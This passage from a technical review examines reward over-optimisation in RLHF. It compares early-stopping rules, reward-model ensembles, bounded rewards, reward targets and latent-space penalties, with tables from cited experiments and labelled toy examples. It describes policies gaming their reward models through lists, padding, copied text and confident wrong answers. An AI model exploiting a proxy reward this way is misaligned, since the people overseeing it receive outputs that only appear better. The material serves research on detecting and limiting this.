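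Waiting for the proxy reward to plateau means stopping far too late, because the reward keeps rising after quality peaks. A plateau can still be a good reason to end a run. Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, rescaled the advantages in every batch to a standard size. When the reward stopped improving, the updates stayed as large as before but became chaotic, and the model gradually got worse. Ending the run at the plateau saves compute and avoids this damage, but the team still has to look for the best checkpoint among the earlier ones.

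The two-decline rule keeps checkpoint 2, although the true peak is checkpoint 3, and loses only 0.9 points of true win rate. Checkpoint 2's measured win rate was 2.4 points too high, so the team should expect about 64% on fresh prompts, not 66.5%. The rule also doesn't stop training at checkpoint 3, where the measured drop was noise. Stopping after a single decline would have kept the same checkpoint here, but it is riskier. The true win rate rises by 3.6 points between checkpoints 1 and 2, yet noise would make it appear to fall about one time in seven.

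Two successive declines can also be noise. If quality is flat and the errors in the scores are independent, three successive scores will each be lower than the last one time in six. Across eight equally good checkpoints, there is a 67% chance of at least one such run. Stopping on a real plateau doesn't reduce quality, but the team shouldn't treat the stop as evidence of over-optimisation.

A stricter rule would also require the combined drop to exceed two standard errors. This reduces the chance of a false alarm over eight equally good checkpoints to below 14%. In the invented run, this rule would stop training at checkpoint 7 instead of 6 and still keep checkpoint 2, so its only drawback would be the extra compute.

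### Two declines in a simulator

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the two-decline rule on a larger scale in *EvalStop*. They wanted to save computing time on a shared cluster by stopping RLHF runs that were getting worse. Their system ends a run after two successive declines in an evaluation score and keeps that run's best checkpoint.

The tests used a simulator, with no language models. Each simulation had 200 fine-tuning jobs, about 80% of them RLHF runs. In 60% of the RLHF runs, the score peaked at 55–75% of the planned training and then fell. In the other 40%, it kept rising until the end. The stopping rules received noisy scores but no information about which kind of run produced them.

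| Rule | Precision | Over-optimised runs caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two successive declines | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Stop at 65% of planned training | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |
| Stop when training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |

Precision is the share of stopped runs that were over-optimised. Stopping at a fixed point has a precision of 57.1% only because roughly that share of the RLHF runs were over-optimised. When that share was reduced to 20%, the precision of stopping at a fixed point also fell to 20%, while the precision of the two-decline rule was still 89.1%.

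The fixed-point rule stops every RLHF run, so its false-positive rate among healthy RLHF runs should be 100%. The published rate of 64.5% makes sense only if the total also includes the other fine-tuning jobs, which the rule never stops. The two-decline rule's false-positive rate among healthy RLHF runs alone would then be a little over 2%, which is still very low.

The false-alarm rate is low partly because the simulator's healthy runs improve all the way through, so noise rarely makes them decline twice in a row. At the default interval, which allows about six evaluations per run, a flat run would have about a 52% chance of two successive declines. Real PPO runs often level off, but the simulator doesn't include this case.

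More noise also made the rule less reliable. When the standard deviation in the scores rose from 0.05 to 0.12, precision fell from 91.3% to 81.1% and the false-positive rate rose from 7.2% to 14.0%. If the scores were win rates, a standard deviation of 0.05 would correspond to 100 comparisons per checkpoint, and 0.12 to about 17.

The number of declines required before stopping has to suit the evaluation interval. With evaluations every 15% of training, requiring four declines stopped only 2 jobs on average, compared with 93 when requiring two, because few evaluations remained after the peak. Evaluating every 5% of training saved 24.1% of the planned compute, while evaluating every 30% saved 0.7%.

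The simulation shows that the rule can separate runs that peak and fall from runs that keep rising, under noise of a known size. It can't show how often real runs follow either pattern, because the researchers chose the curves. Zhang and colleagues say the main test still missing is applying the rule to records of real training runs.

### Stopping on outliers or on capability tests

Miao and colleagues stopped a PPO run of Llama 2 7B when the share of responses that were outliers in their reward model's latent space rose. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting policy beat both the policy from an ordinary run without early stopping and the policy from a run with a KL penalty. They show the win rates only in a plot.

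This is better evidence than a simulation, but it covers only one model, and the comparison with the KL penalty depends on the choice of λ. It also relies on GPT-4's judgement, as the earlier tests of the detector did.

Kutalev and Markoff tracked their 7-billion-parameter model on several benchmarks during PPO training, including GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions). They used a criterion for stopping that was met if any of these scores began to fall. The final model's scores were about as good as before training, or only slightly lower.

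Yet in side-by-side comparisons with the supervised model, the PPO model was better on some types of task and worse on others. Using the benchmarks had preserved the skills they covered, but not the quality of open-ended answers. Kutalev and Markoff suspected that the cause was their reward model, which was trained on other models' responses. On pairs of summaries from their own model where people preferred the shorter one, the reward model agreed with people only 33.7% of the time.

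Capability tests can therefore help limit damage, but they are a poor way to find the peak in output quality. Tracking more of them also makes false alarms more likely. If each of five tests has an independent 5% chance of an apparent decline at each evaluation, at least one will appear to decline about 23% of the time. A team that stops at the first decline needs to decide in advance how large a drop counts.

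### A stopping rule with a guarantee

All these methods need some evidence about quality during the run. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that uses only the proxy reward and the policy's behaviour, but it assumes a limit on how far the proxy can be from the true reward.

The rule comes from a geometric description of reinforcement learning. For a task with a finite number of states and actions, they describe a policy by a list of numbers η that records how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A reward function is also a list, with one number for each action in each state. The policy's expected total reward is the sum of the products of the two lists:

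J(π) = η · R.

The possible values of η form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. At first, training moves η straight in the direction of the proxy reward R₁. If the true reward R₀ points less than 90° away from R₁, the true reward rises too. Eventually η reaches a face of the solid, because the policy can't take an action more than 100% of the time. To increase the proxy further, η has to move along that face, which may lower the true reward.

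Suppose the team knows that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ. If training is moving at an angle α from the proxy, the direction of movement could be up to α + θ from the true reward. Once this sum exceeds 90°, the true reward may be falling. The rule is therefore to stop at the first policy π_i for which

( J₁(π_{i+1}) − J₁(π_i) ) / ‖η_{i+1} − η_i‖ < sin(θ) ‖R₁‖.

The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of change in behaviour. On the right, ‖R₁‖ is the length of the proxy reward vector after removing any part that can't affect the ranking of policies. Dividing both sides by ‖R₁‖ gives cos α < sin θ, or equivalently α + θ > 90°.

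With θ = 30°, the threshold is sin 30° = 0.5. If both reward vectors have a length of 1, a run might look like this:

| Stage | α | Proxy gain per unit moved | Worst-case true gain per unit moved | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the solid | 0° | 1.00 | 0.87 | Continue |
| Along one face | 50° | 0.64 | 0.17 | Continue |
| Along the next face | 70° | 0.34 | −0.17 | Stop |

The rule stops training while the proxy reward is still rising. If the angle between the rewards were really 45°, the true reward could already fall in the second stage, at a rate of cos 95°, or −0.09. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that if the assumed angle θ is too small, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. If θ is too large, the rule still prevents over-optimisation but stops training sooner than necessary.

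They tested the rule on small artificial tasks, such as moving through a grid, with up to 512 states in one family of tasks. They constructed both rewards, so they knew the angle between them. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. With the rule, this never happened, but the policies lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the task. The rule stops as soon as any possible true reward might fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising.

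Nobody has shown how to find θ for a language model. The bound on the angle has to account for every possible response, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens. Accuracy on held-out pairs only tests the reward model on the responses in those pairs.

One commenter on the researchers' blog post, also called *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, objected that this assumes away the central problem. In the standard examples of Goodhart's law, the proxy fails completely in new situations rather than being slightly wrong everywhere, as when a government pays for dead snakes and people start farming them. Another commenter doubted that training a language model resembles the steepest-ascent path in the theory.

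The objection doesn't affect the theorem, which holds whenever the bound does. But in RLHF, the bound would have to cover the unfamiliar responses where reward models are least reliable, so a team that could justify it would already know most of what it needs to know about its reward model. The researchers recommend the method when avoiding over-optimisation matters much more than good performance. They also suggest alternating between training and data collection, with the team gathering new judgements about the true reward whenever the current bound no longer guarantees that further training is safe.

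## Can a better reward make early stopping unnecessary?

PPO lowers quality because it finds responses that the reward model overrates, so a reward with fewer exploitable errors should allow longer training. Researchers have tried combining several reward models, limiting the reward a response can earn, penalising unusual responses and updating the reward model as the policy changes. Most of these methods delayed the fall in quality, and some prevented it throughout the experiment. But few experiments compared the result with the best checkpoint of an ordinary run, which early stopping would have kept.

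### Several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, a response that fools one of them may not fool the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained ensembles of five reward models on the same comparisons. The five differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. During PPO, the researchers combined the five scores by taking their mean, their minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of their variance. Some invented scores show the difference:

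| Response | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Bad, overrated by one model | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 5.0 | 1.16 | 0.1 | −0.69 |
| Bad, overrated by all five | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.00 | 1.9 | 2.00 |

The mean ranks the second response above the good one, while the other two rules rank it below. All three rules rank the third response above the good one, because the models all give it similarly high scores.

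Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, 44-million-parameter reward models in the main runs and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They also flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement between labellers. Over 3,000 PPO steps without a KL penalty, using the ensemble's minimum reward or penalising its variance reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. With either method, adding a small KL penalty (λ = 0.01) stopped the gold reward from falling. A single reward model needed λ = 0.2 to prevent the fall, and this larger penalty considerably lowered its final gold reward.

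The scores also showed that the policy was exploiting disagreement among the five reward models. With the flipped labels, the variance among the models grew to about 2.5 times its initial value when PPO maximised their mean score, but to only about 1.2 times with the variance penalty.

The researchers then extended one set of runs to 10,000 steps. Gold reward in the ensemble runs stayed close to its best level, and the researchers concluded that ensembling "removes the need for early stopping". This is a strong conclusion to draw from one configuration, with 44-million-parameter reward models and λ = 0.01. The KL penalty may also have held the policy at a roughly constant distance from the initial policy, so the extra steps added little optimisation. Their runs without a penalty still over-optimised within 3,000 steps.

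The judge was a reward model, so higher scores don't guarantee more accurate answers. In one set of published samples, the policies were asked for the airport closest to Seattle. The policy trained against a single reward model correctly named Seattle-Tacoma, put it 10 miles from the city centre and then repeated that it was "a major hub" until the answer ended. The policies trained with the minimum and the variance penalty wrote much better prose, but they put the same airport 43 miles away and "about 70 miles east" of the city, when it is about 14 miles south.

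### When all the reward models make the same mistake

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether reward models built on the same pretrained model are too similar. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Some ensembles combined five models with different pretraining seeds, and others combined five fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model.

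The 25 models scored almost the same on ordinary accuracy tests. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, their accuracy on held-out summary pairs averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of these models each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one only 40% of the time if their pretraining differed, and 57% of the time if it was the same.

The researchers ran PPO for 20,000 steps at several values of λ and kept the last checkpoint each time. The table gives the average scores that a larger T5 reward model assigned to Reddit summaries. The ensembles used the mean of their members' scores.

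| Reward used in PPO | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.03 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, 220 million parameters | −0.40 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| Five, different pretraining, 220 million | −0.37 | −0.34 | −0.82 |
| One model, 770 million | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| Five, same pretraining, 770 million | 0.78 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| Five, different pretraining, 770 million | 0.86 | 1.85 | 2.04 |
| One model, 3 billion | 0.79 | 1.59 | 1.73 |
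| Five, different pretraining, 3 billion | 0.96 | 2.00 | 2.37 |

With the smallest reward models, quality rose and then fell as λ decreased, with or without an ensemble. The ensemble's quality peaked at a smaller λ and fell less sharply afterwards. With 770-million-parameter reward models, quality kept rising as λ decreased to 0.01 only when the ensemble members had different pretraining.

The T5 judge was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, so it probably shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model that wasn't trained on those comparisons. It too preferred the policies trained with ensembles, but its judgements showed more over-optimisation than the T5 judge's, with win rates falling as KL divergence rose.

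They then looked for output patterns that every member of an ensemble rewarded. In the preference data for a chat assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After PPO against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the post. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

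A simple model of the errors explains why the ensembles didn't help. Suppose that reward model i scores a response as

r_i = q + b + e_i,

where q is true quality, b is an error common to all the models and e_i is an independent error with variance s². The mean of m models has error b plus a random part with variance s²/m. Five models cut the random variance by 80%, and a thousand would nearly remove it, but b stays the same. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved a corresponding result for the optimised policy. With unbiased reward models, a growing ensemble leads to the policy that the gold reward would have produced. With a shared bias, it leads to the policy that is optimal for the biased average.

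Taking the minimum or subtracting the variance doesn't solve this problem either, because both treat agreement as evidence of accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles tend to register uncertainty in borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can be wrong in the same way.

The two teams may have reached different conclusions partly because they used different training labels. Coste and colleagues took their labels from the gold model and added random errors, so the labels contained no consistent human bias for the reward models to learn. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for the summaries and the chat assistant. Their results are therefore more relevant to real RLHF, where labellers may share a bias towards copied sentences or confident answers.

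### A limit on the reward

Another approach keeps a single reward model but gives the policy less to gain from very high scores. In Fu and colleagues' method, Preference As Reward (PAR), the reward is

r_PAR = σ( r(x,y) − r(x,y_ref) ),

where y_ref is a response from the reference policy to the same prompt, and σ is the function from the Bradley-Terry model. The result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that someone would prefer the policy's response to the reference response. It always lies between 0 and 1. By default, the method averages this over ten reference responses, though one worked about as well.

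When the two responses score the same, raising the policy's score by 0.1 points adds about 0.025 to the PAR reward. When the policy's response is already 5 points ahead, the same increase adds less than 0.001. The value function is also easier to learn, because it no longer has to predict occasional very large rewards.

In the earlier toy example, PAR makes true quality peak higher and later, but doesn't stop it from falling afterwards. Ordinary, good and overrated responses scored 0, 1 and 2, and their true quality was 0, 1 and −1. Compared with a reference response that scores 0, their PAR rewards are 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88. The overrated response's advantage over an ordinary one is now 1.6 times the good response's advantage, down from twice. With the same simplified training, true quality peaks at 0.67 around round 166, compared with 0.49 around round 29 with the raw scores. It then falls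 to 0.06 by round 300 and −0.60 by round 400, because the overrated response still has the highest reward.

In Fu and colleagues' Gemma2-2B runs, DeepSeek-V3 again compared each policy with the supervised model, this time on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark and after one pass through about 33,000 training examples:

| Training reward | Win rate, corrected for length |
|---|---|
| Unmodified score | 0.1% |
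| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running mean | 0.0% |
| One reward model made by averaging the weights of five (WARM) | 60.7% |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

Clipping probably failed because its limits rise with the running mean of the policy's scores, so the policy can keep increasing its reward. During a second pass of training, win rates declined for WARM and the rescaled score but stayed high for PAR.

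The unmodified run is a very weak baseline, because its policy lost almost every comparison. When asked for slides about chips in aerospace, the policy wrote of "VELCRO-ing silicon's sacred architectural realm". Any team that looked at the outputs would have stopped training much earlier. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR has only a limited effect on the win rate of the best checkpoint. They say its main benefit is that the win rate stays high for longer, so the exact stopping time matters less.

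They suggest stopping when the PAR reward levels off, which in their runs happened while the win rate was still high. This is more sensible than waiting for an ordinary proxy reward to level off. But the PAR reward can't exceed 1, so it has to level off eventually, and the plateau doesn't show that quality has stopped improving or started to fall. The reward model's preferences tracked DeepSeek-V3's verdicts only up to a predicted preference of about 0.8. The slope of σ there is still 64% of its maximum, so PAR continues to reward higher scores in the range where they are least reliable.

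Results on other models varied. With Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary PPO collapsed, while PPO with PAR kept its win rate above 60%. With GRPO on the same model, the win rate fell under both rewards, ending near 62% with PAR and 52% without. Qwen3-4B showed no clear over-optimisation, and with GRPO it did slightly better without PAR (84% against 81%). In a small human check, two of the researchers judged 200 pairs and preferred the PAR policy 70.0% and 71.5% of the time, close to the automated judge's 68.5%. The pairs were pooled from all checkpoints, so the check can't show whether quality declined late in training.

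Wang and colleagues conclude in their survey that reshaping a reward fails under very aggressive optimisation, and they recommend combining it with a limit on how far the policy moves.

### A target for each reward

Many teams train on a weighted sum of several rewards, such as one for helpfulness and one for safety. This makes early stopping harder, because the rewards can stop being useful at different times. If more safety training starts to cause needless refusals while helpfulness is still improving, no single stopping point suits both.

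The rewards also affect one another. Suppose that a and b are two rewards and true quality is

Q = 4a + 4b − a² − b² − ab,

where the last term is the harm from a side effect that both encourage, such as padding. Suppose too that training on either reward alone raises the other by half as much. When a team trains on a alone, quality is highest at a = 1.71, and the same goes for b. But when it trains on both, the best point is a = b = 1.33, where Q = 5.33. If the team pushes both to 1.71, the side effects add up and Q falls to 4.90.

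Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, found this kind of interaction in a real model. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, with one reward for overlap with the original reply (the METEOR score) and one for matching its intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other automatic measures of text quality and diversity as a substitute for true quality. When they trained on either reward alone, this average rose and then fell, and they called the reward level at its peak a proxy point. A surface fitted to all the runs peaked at a different pair of reward values from the two proxy points found separately.

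Their method treats these values as targets. The policy tries to stay as close as possible to the reference policy while bringing each reward to its target, θ_i. After each batch, the algorithm adjusts the weight w_i of each reward:

w_i ← w_i + η(θ_i − v_i),

where v_i is the reward's current average and η is a step size. If the target is 0.50 and the average is 0.40, the weight rises. If the average is 0.55, the weight falls, and in the version that did best it can become negative, so that training pushes the reward back down.

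Over 128,000 steps and five random seeds, this version scored higher than PPO with fixed weights. The comparison was reasonably fair, because the researchers chose the fixed weights from ten runs, the same number they used to find the targets. When they trained both for three times as long, the constrained policy was more stable. Raising or lowering the targets by 10% gave worse results, as did using the proxy points found separately for each reward.

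Quality stays high here because the algorithm stops increasing each reward once it reaches a level where quality was known to be high. Someone still has to find that level by measuring quality, as Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge. They also tried adjusting these levels during a single run of 256,000 steps, using repeated measurements of quality. This used much less compute, but it made the quality measure part of the optimisation, which carries the usual risk of over-optimising that measure too.

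The method also works with one reward model. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplements it as a baseline. To set the target, the researchers ran PPO several times without a KL penalty, plotted the gold scores and took the most conservative peak. This amounts to early stopping, with the stopping point expressed as a reward instead of a training step.

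A target found this way may not carry over exactly. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, runs with a KL penalty had a higher proxy reward at a given KL divergence than runs without one, but no higher gold reward. If that holds here, a constrained run would reach the target reward before its best quality, and training would stop too early, which is safer than stopping too late.

### A penalty on unusual responses

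Ensembles fail when their members extrapolate in the same way, so it may be better to penalise distance from familiar responses directly. InfoRM, the reward model behind the outlier test described earlier, compresses each response into a vector s. Miao and colleagues turned the test into a penalty by training the policy on

r(x,y) − γ √( (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) ),

which subtracts γ times the Mahalanobis distance, with the same mean μ and covariance Σ as in the test.

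They also showed that the penalty is equivalent to a cautious estimate of the reward. Suppose that the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in s, with weights θ, and that the vectors have been centred so that μ = 0. The comparisons don't determine θ exactly. They only narrow it down to a region around the best estimate θ̂:

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ̂) ≤ B.

The lowest score that any θ in this region gives a response is

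θ̂ᵀs − √B √(sᵀΣ⁻¹s),

which is the estimated score minus a multiple of the same distance. In directions where the reference responses hardly vary, the comparisons contain little information about θ, so the lowest plausible score is far below the estimate. The result assumes that the score is linear in s and that the comparisons use typical responses from the reference policy.

These are GPT-4's verdicts on the Llama 2 7B policy trained with InfoRM and the penalty. The remaining comparisons were ties.

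| Opponent | Helpfulness prompts: won / lost | Harmlessness prompts: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 59.8% / 10.9% | 65.8% / 6.4% |
| Ordinary reward model with KL penalty | 66.3% / 9.6% | 42.8% / 16.1% |
| Ensemble, minimum score | 45.5% / 16.7% | 51.3% / 14.9% |
| InfoRM with KL penalty | 57.0% / 13.0% | 30.0% / 24.2% |
| InfoRM alone | 28.2% / 24.2% | 39.2% / 16.3% |

On helpfulness prompts, InfoRM alone was nearly as good as InfoRM with the penalty, so most of the improvement came from the reward model. The penalty mattered more on harmlessness prompts. In the win-rate curves, InfoRM alone eliminated the late fall in quality on helpfulness prompts but only part of it on harmlessness prompts, where adding the penalty kept quality stable.

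InfoRM's advantage over an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty was less consistent. Without its own penalty, InfoRM lost more often than it won on harmlessness prompts with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B.

The penalty also can't detect changes in how often the policy produces a type of response, because it applies to one response at a time. If 8% of the reference policy's responses are lists, a list is not unusual, so the policy could answer every question with a list without producing an outlier. A KL penalty would discourage that change in frequency.

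The energy-loss detector can also be used as a penalty that subtracts reward when a response's energy loss is excessive. Energy loss is measured from the policy, so the same value can come to mean something different as training changes the policy's weights, whereas InfoRM stays fixed.

### New comparisons during training

The most direct remedy is to pause PPO after a while, have people compare the policy's current responses, retrain the reward model with those comparisons and then resume PPO.

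Gao and colleagues' PPO curve gives a prediction for this. Suppose that a run covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, and that α and β stay the same. Each round covers d/k and gains (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)). Adding up the k rounds gives

R = d(α − β ln d) + βd ln k.

Retraining therefore adds βd ln k to the gain. In the earlier example, with α = 1 and β = 0.4, a single run peaks at d = 4.5 with a gain of 1.8 standard deviations. Splitting the same distance into four rounds adds 0.4 × 4.5 × ln 4, or about 2.5, for a total gain of about 4.3.

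The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that distances add up in a straight line and that the fourth round offers as much room for improvement as the first. Under these assumptions, quality would rise without limit given enough rounds. Even then, quality would peak at some distance within each round and fall if the round continued past it.

Wolf and colleagues' study of iterated RLHF tested the idea on the AlpacaFarm benchmark with a gold reward model. Over-optimisation became less severe in later rounds, as the reward models came closer to the gold model, but the gains also shrank. The formula, by contrast, assumes that α and β stay constant. Restarting each round from the supervised model was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from an over-optimised policy often failed to recover. Choosing a good checkpoint can therefore matter more with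 several rounds, because a bad one becomes the starting point for the next round.

New labels also carry the labellers' own errors, as when Ziegler and colleagues' repeated retraining produced a policy that mostly copied.

### Correcting the reward model without new labels

Collecting comparisons takes time and money, so some methods reuse the old ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives more weight to comparisons between responses that the current policy would be likely to write. A pair's weight is the product of the two responses' probability ratios:

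w = [π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] × [π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)].

The reward model is then fitted mainly to the kinds of responses it is about to score. In the paper's experiments on summarisation and chat, this approach produced better policies than standard RLHF.

This approach works poorly at large distances. If the log-ratios follow a normal distribution and the policy has moved D nats, N weighted comparisons hold about as much information as N e^(−4D) unweighted ones. At 1 nat, 90,000 weighted comparisons hold as much information as about 1,600 unweighted ones, and at 2 nats, about 30. Stiennon and colleagues' good summarisation models were at least 14 nats away. In practice, a team would have to cap or flatten the weights, which brings back part of the mismatch. Weighting also can't supply information about a kind of response that appears in none of the comparisons.

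Huang and colleagues update the reward model during training by giving it access to the policy's hidden states. They found that the hidden states for the same prompt and response differ considerably between training steps, so the reward model can adapt to the current policy instead of staying fixed. Their modified reward model gave higher win rates in the runs described earlier. But because the new information comes from the policy rather than from labellers, it may help the reward model apply what it has already learned about preferences, but it can't show that labellers would dislike a new behaviour.

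Choosing different prompts takes even less work. A team can favour prompts on which the policy's responses currently score low, since these leave more room for real improvement. Fu and colleagues' finding that high predicted preferences are unreliable supports this idea. However, a low score can also mean that the reward model undervalues good answers to that prompt, as when Zheng and colleagues' reward model gave low scores to honest requests for more details. Training on such prompts would teach the policy to stop giving those answers.

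### Were the ordinary runs stopped at the right time?

A method can beat the last checkpoint of an over-optimised run without producing anything better than that run's best checkpoint. The main experiments differ in how well they deal with this:

| Experiment | Policy | Length of run | Main judge | Ordinary run used for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues: ensembles | 1.4 billion parameters | 3,000 steps, extended to 10,000 in one case | 7-billion-parameter gold model | Final policy, at several values of λ |
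| Eisenstein and colleagues: ensembles | T5-large and PaLM 2-XXS | 20,000 steps | Larger reward model and PaLM 2 | Last checkpoint, at several values of λ |
| Fu and colleagues: PAR | 2 to 9 billion | Up to two passes through the data | DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5-nano | Mostly the last checkpoint; little difference at the best one |
| Moskovitz and colleagues: reward targets | GPT-2 | 128,000 steps, then three times as long | Automatic text measures | Fixed weights tuned for 128,000 steps |
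| Miao and colleagues: latent penalty | 7 to 8 billion | All the helpfulness and harmlessness training prompts | GPT-4 | Ordinary PPO, with and without a KL penalty |

After 3,000 steps in Coste and colleagues' experiments, the policy trained with the variance penalty beat those trained on single reward models 63% of the time, as scored by the gold model. But some of the single-model policies had already passed their peak, so part of that margin comes from stopping them too late.

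Eisenstein and colleagues' scores can be compared more fairly because each method can use its own best λ. On Reddit summaries with 770-million-parameter reward models, the best score is 1.51 for a single model and 2.04 for the ensemble with different pretraining. On the chat task with the smallest reward models, the best scores are 1.43 and 1.75 respectively. The ensembles therefore seem to have raised the peak as well as delaying it, although these scores come from the judge that shared their training data.

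A direct test would save checkpoints from an ordinary run and a run with the new method, use the same independent judge to choose the best checkpoint from each, and compare the two on fresh prompts. The run with the new method would then continue well past its best checkpoint, without a KL penalty that might keep the policy from changing much. A team could claim that early stopping is unnecessary only if people, or a judge that doesn't share the reward model's biases, found no decline in output quality during that longer run.
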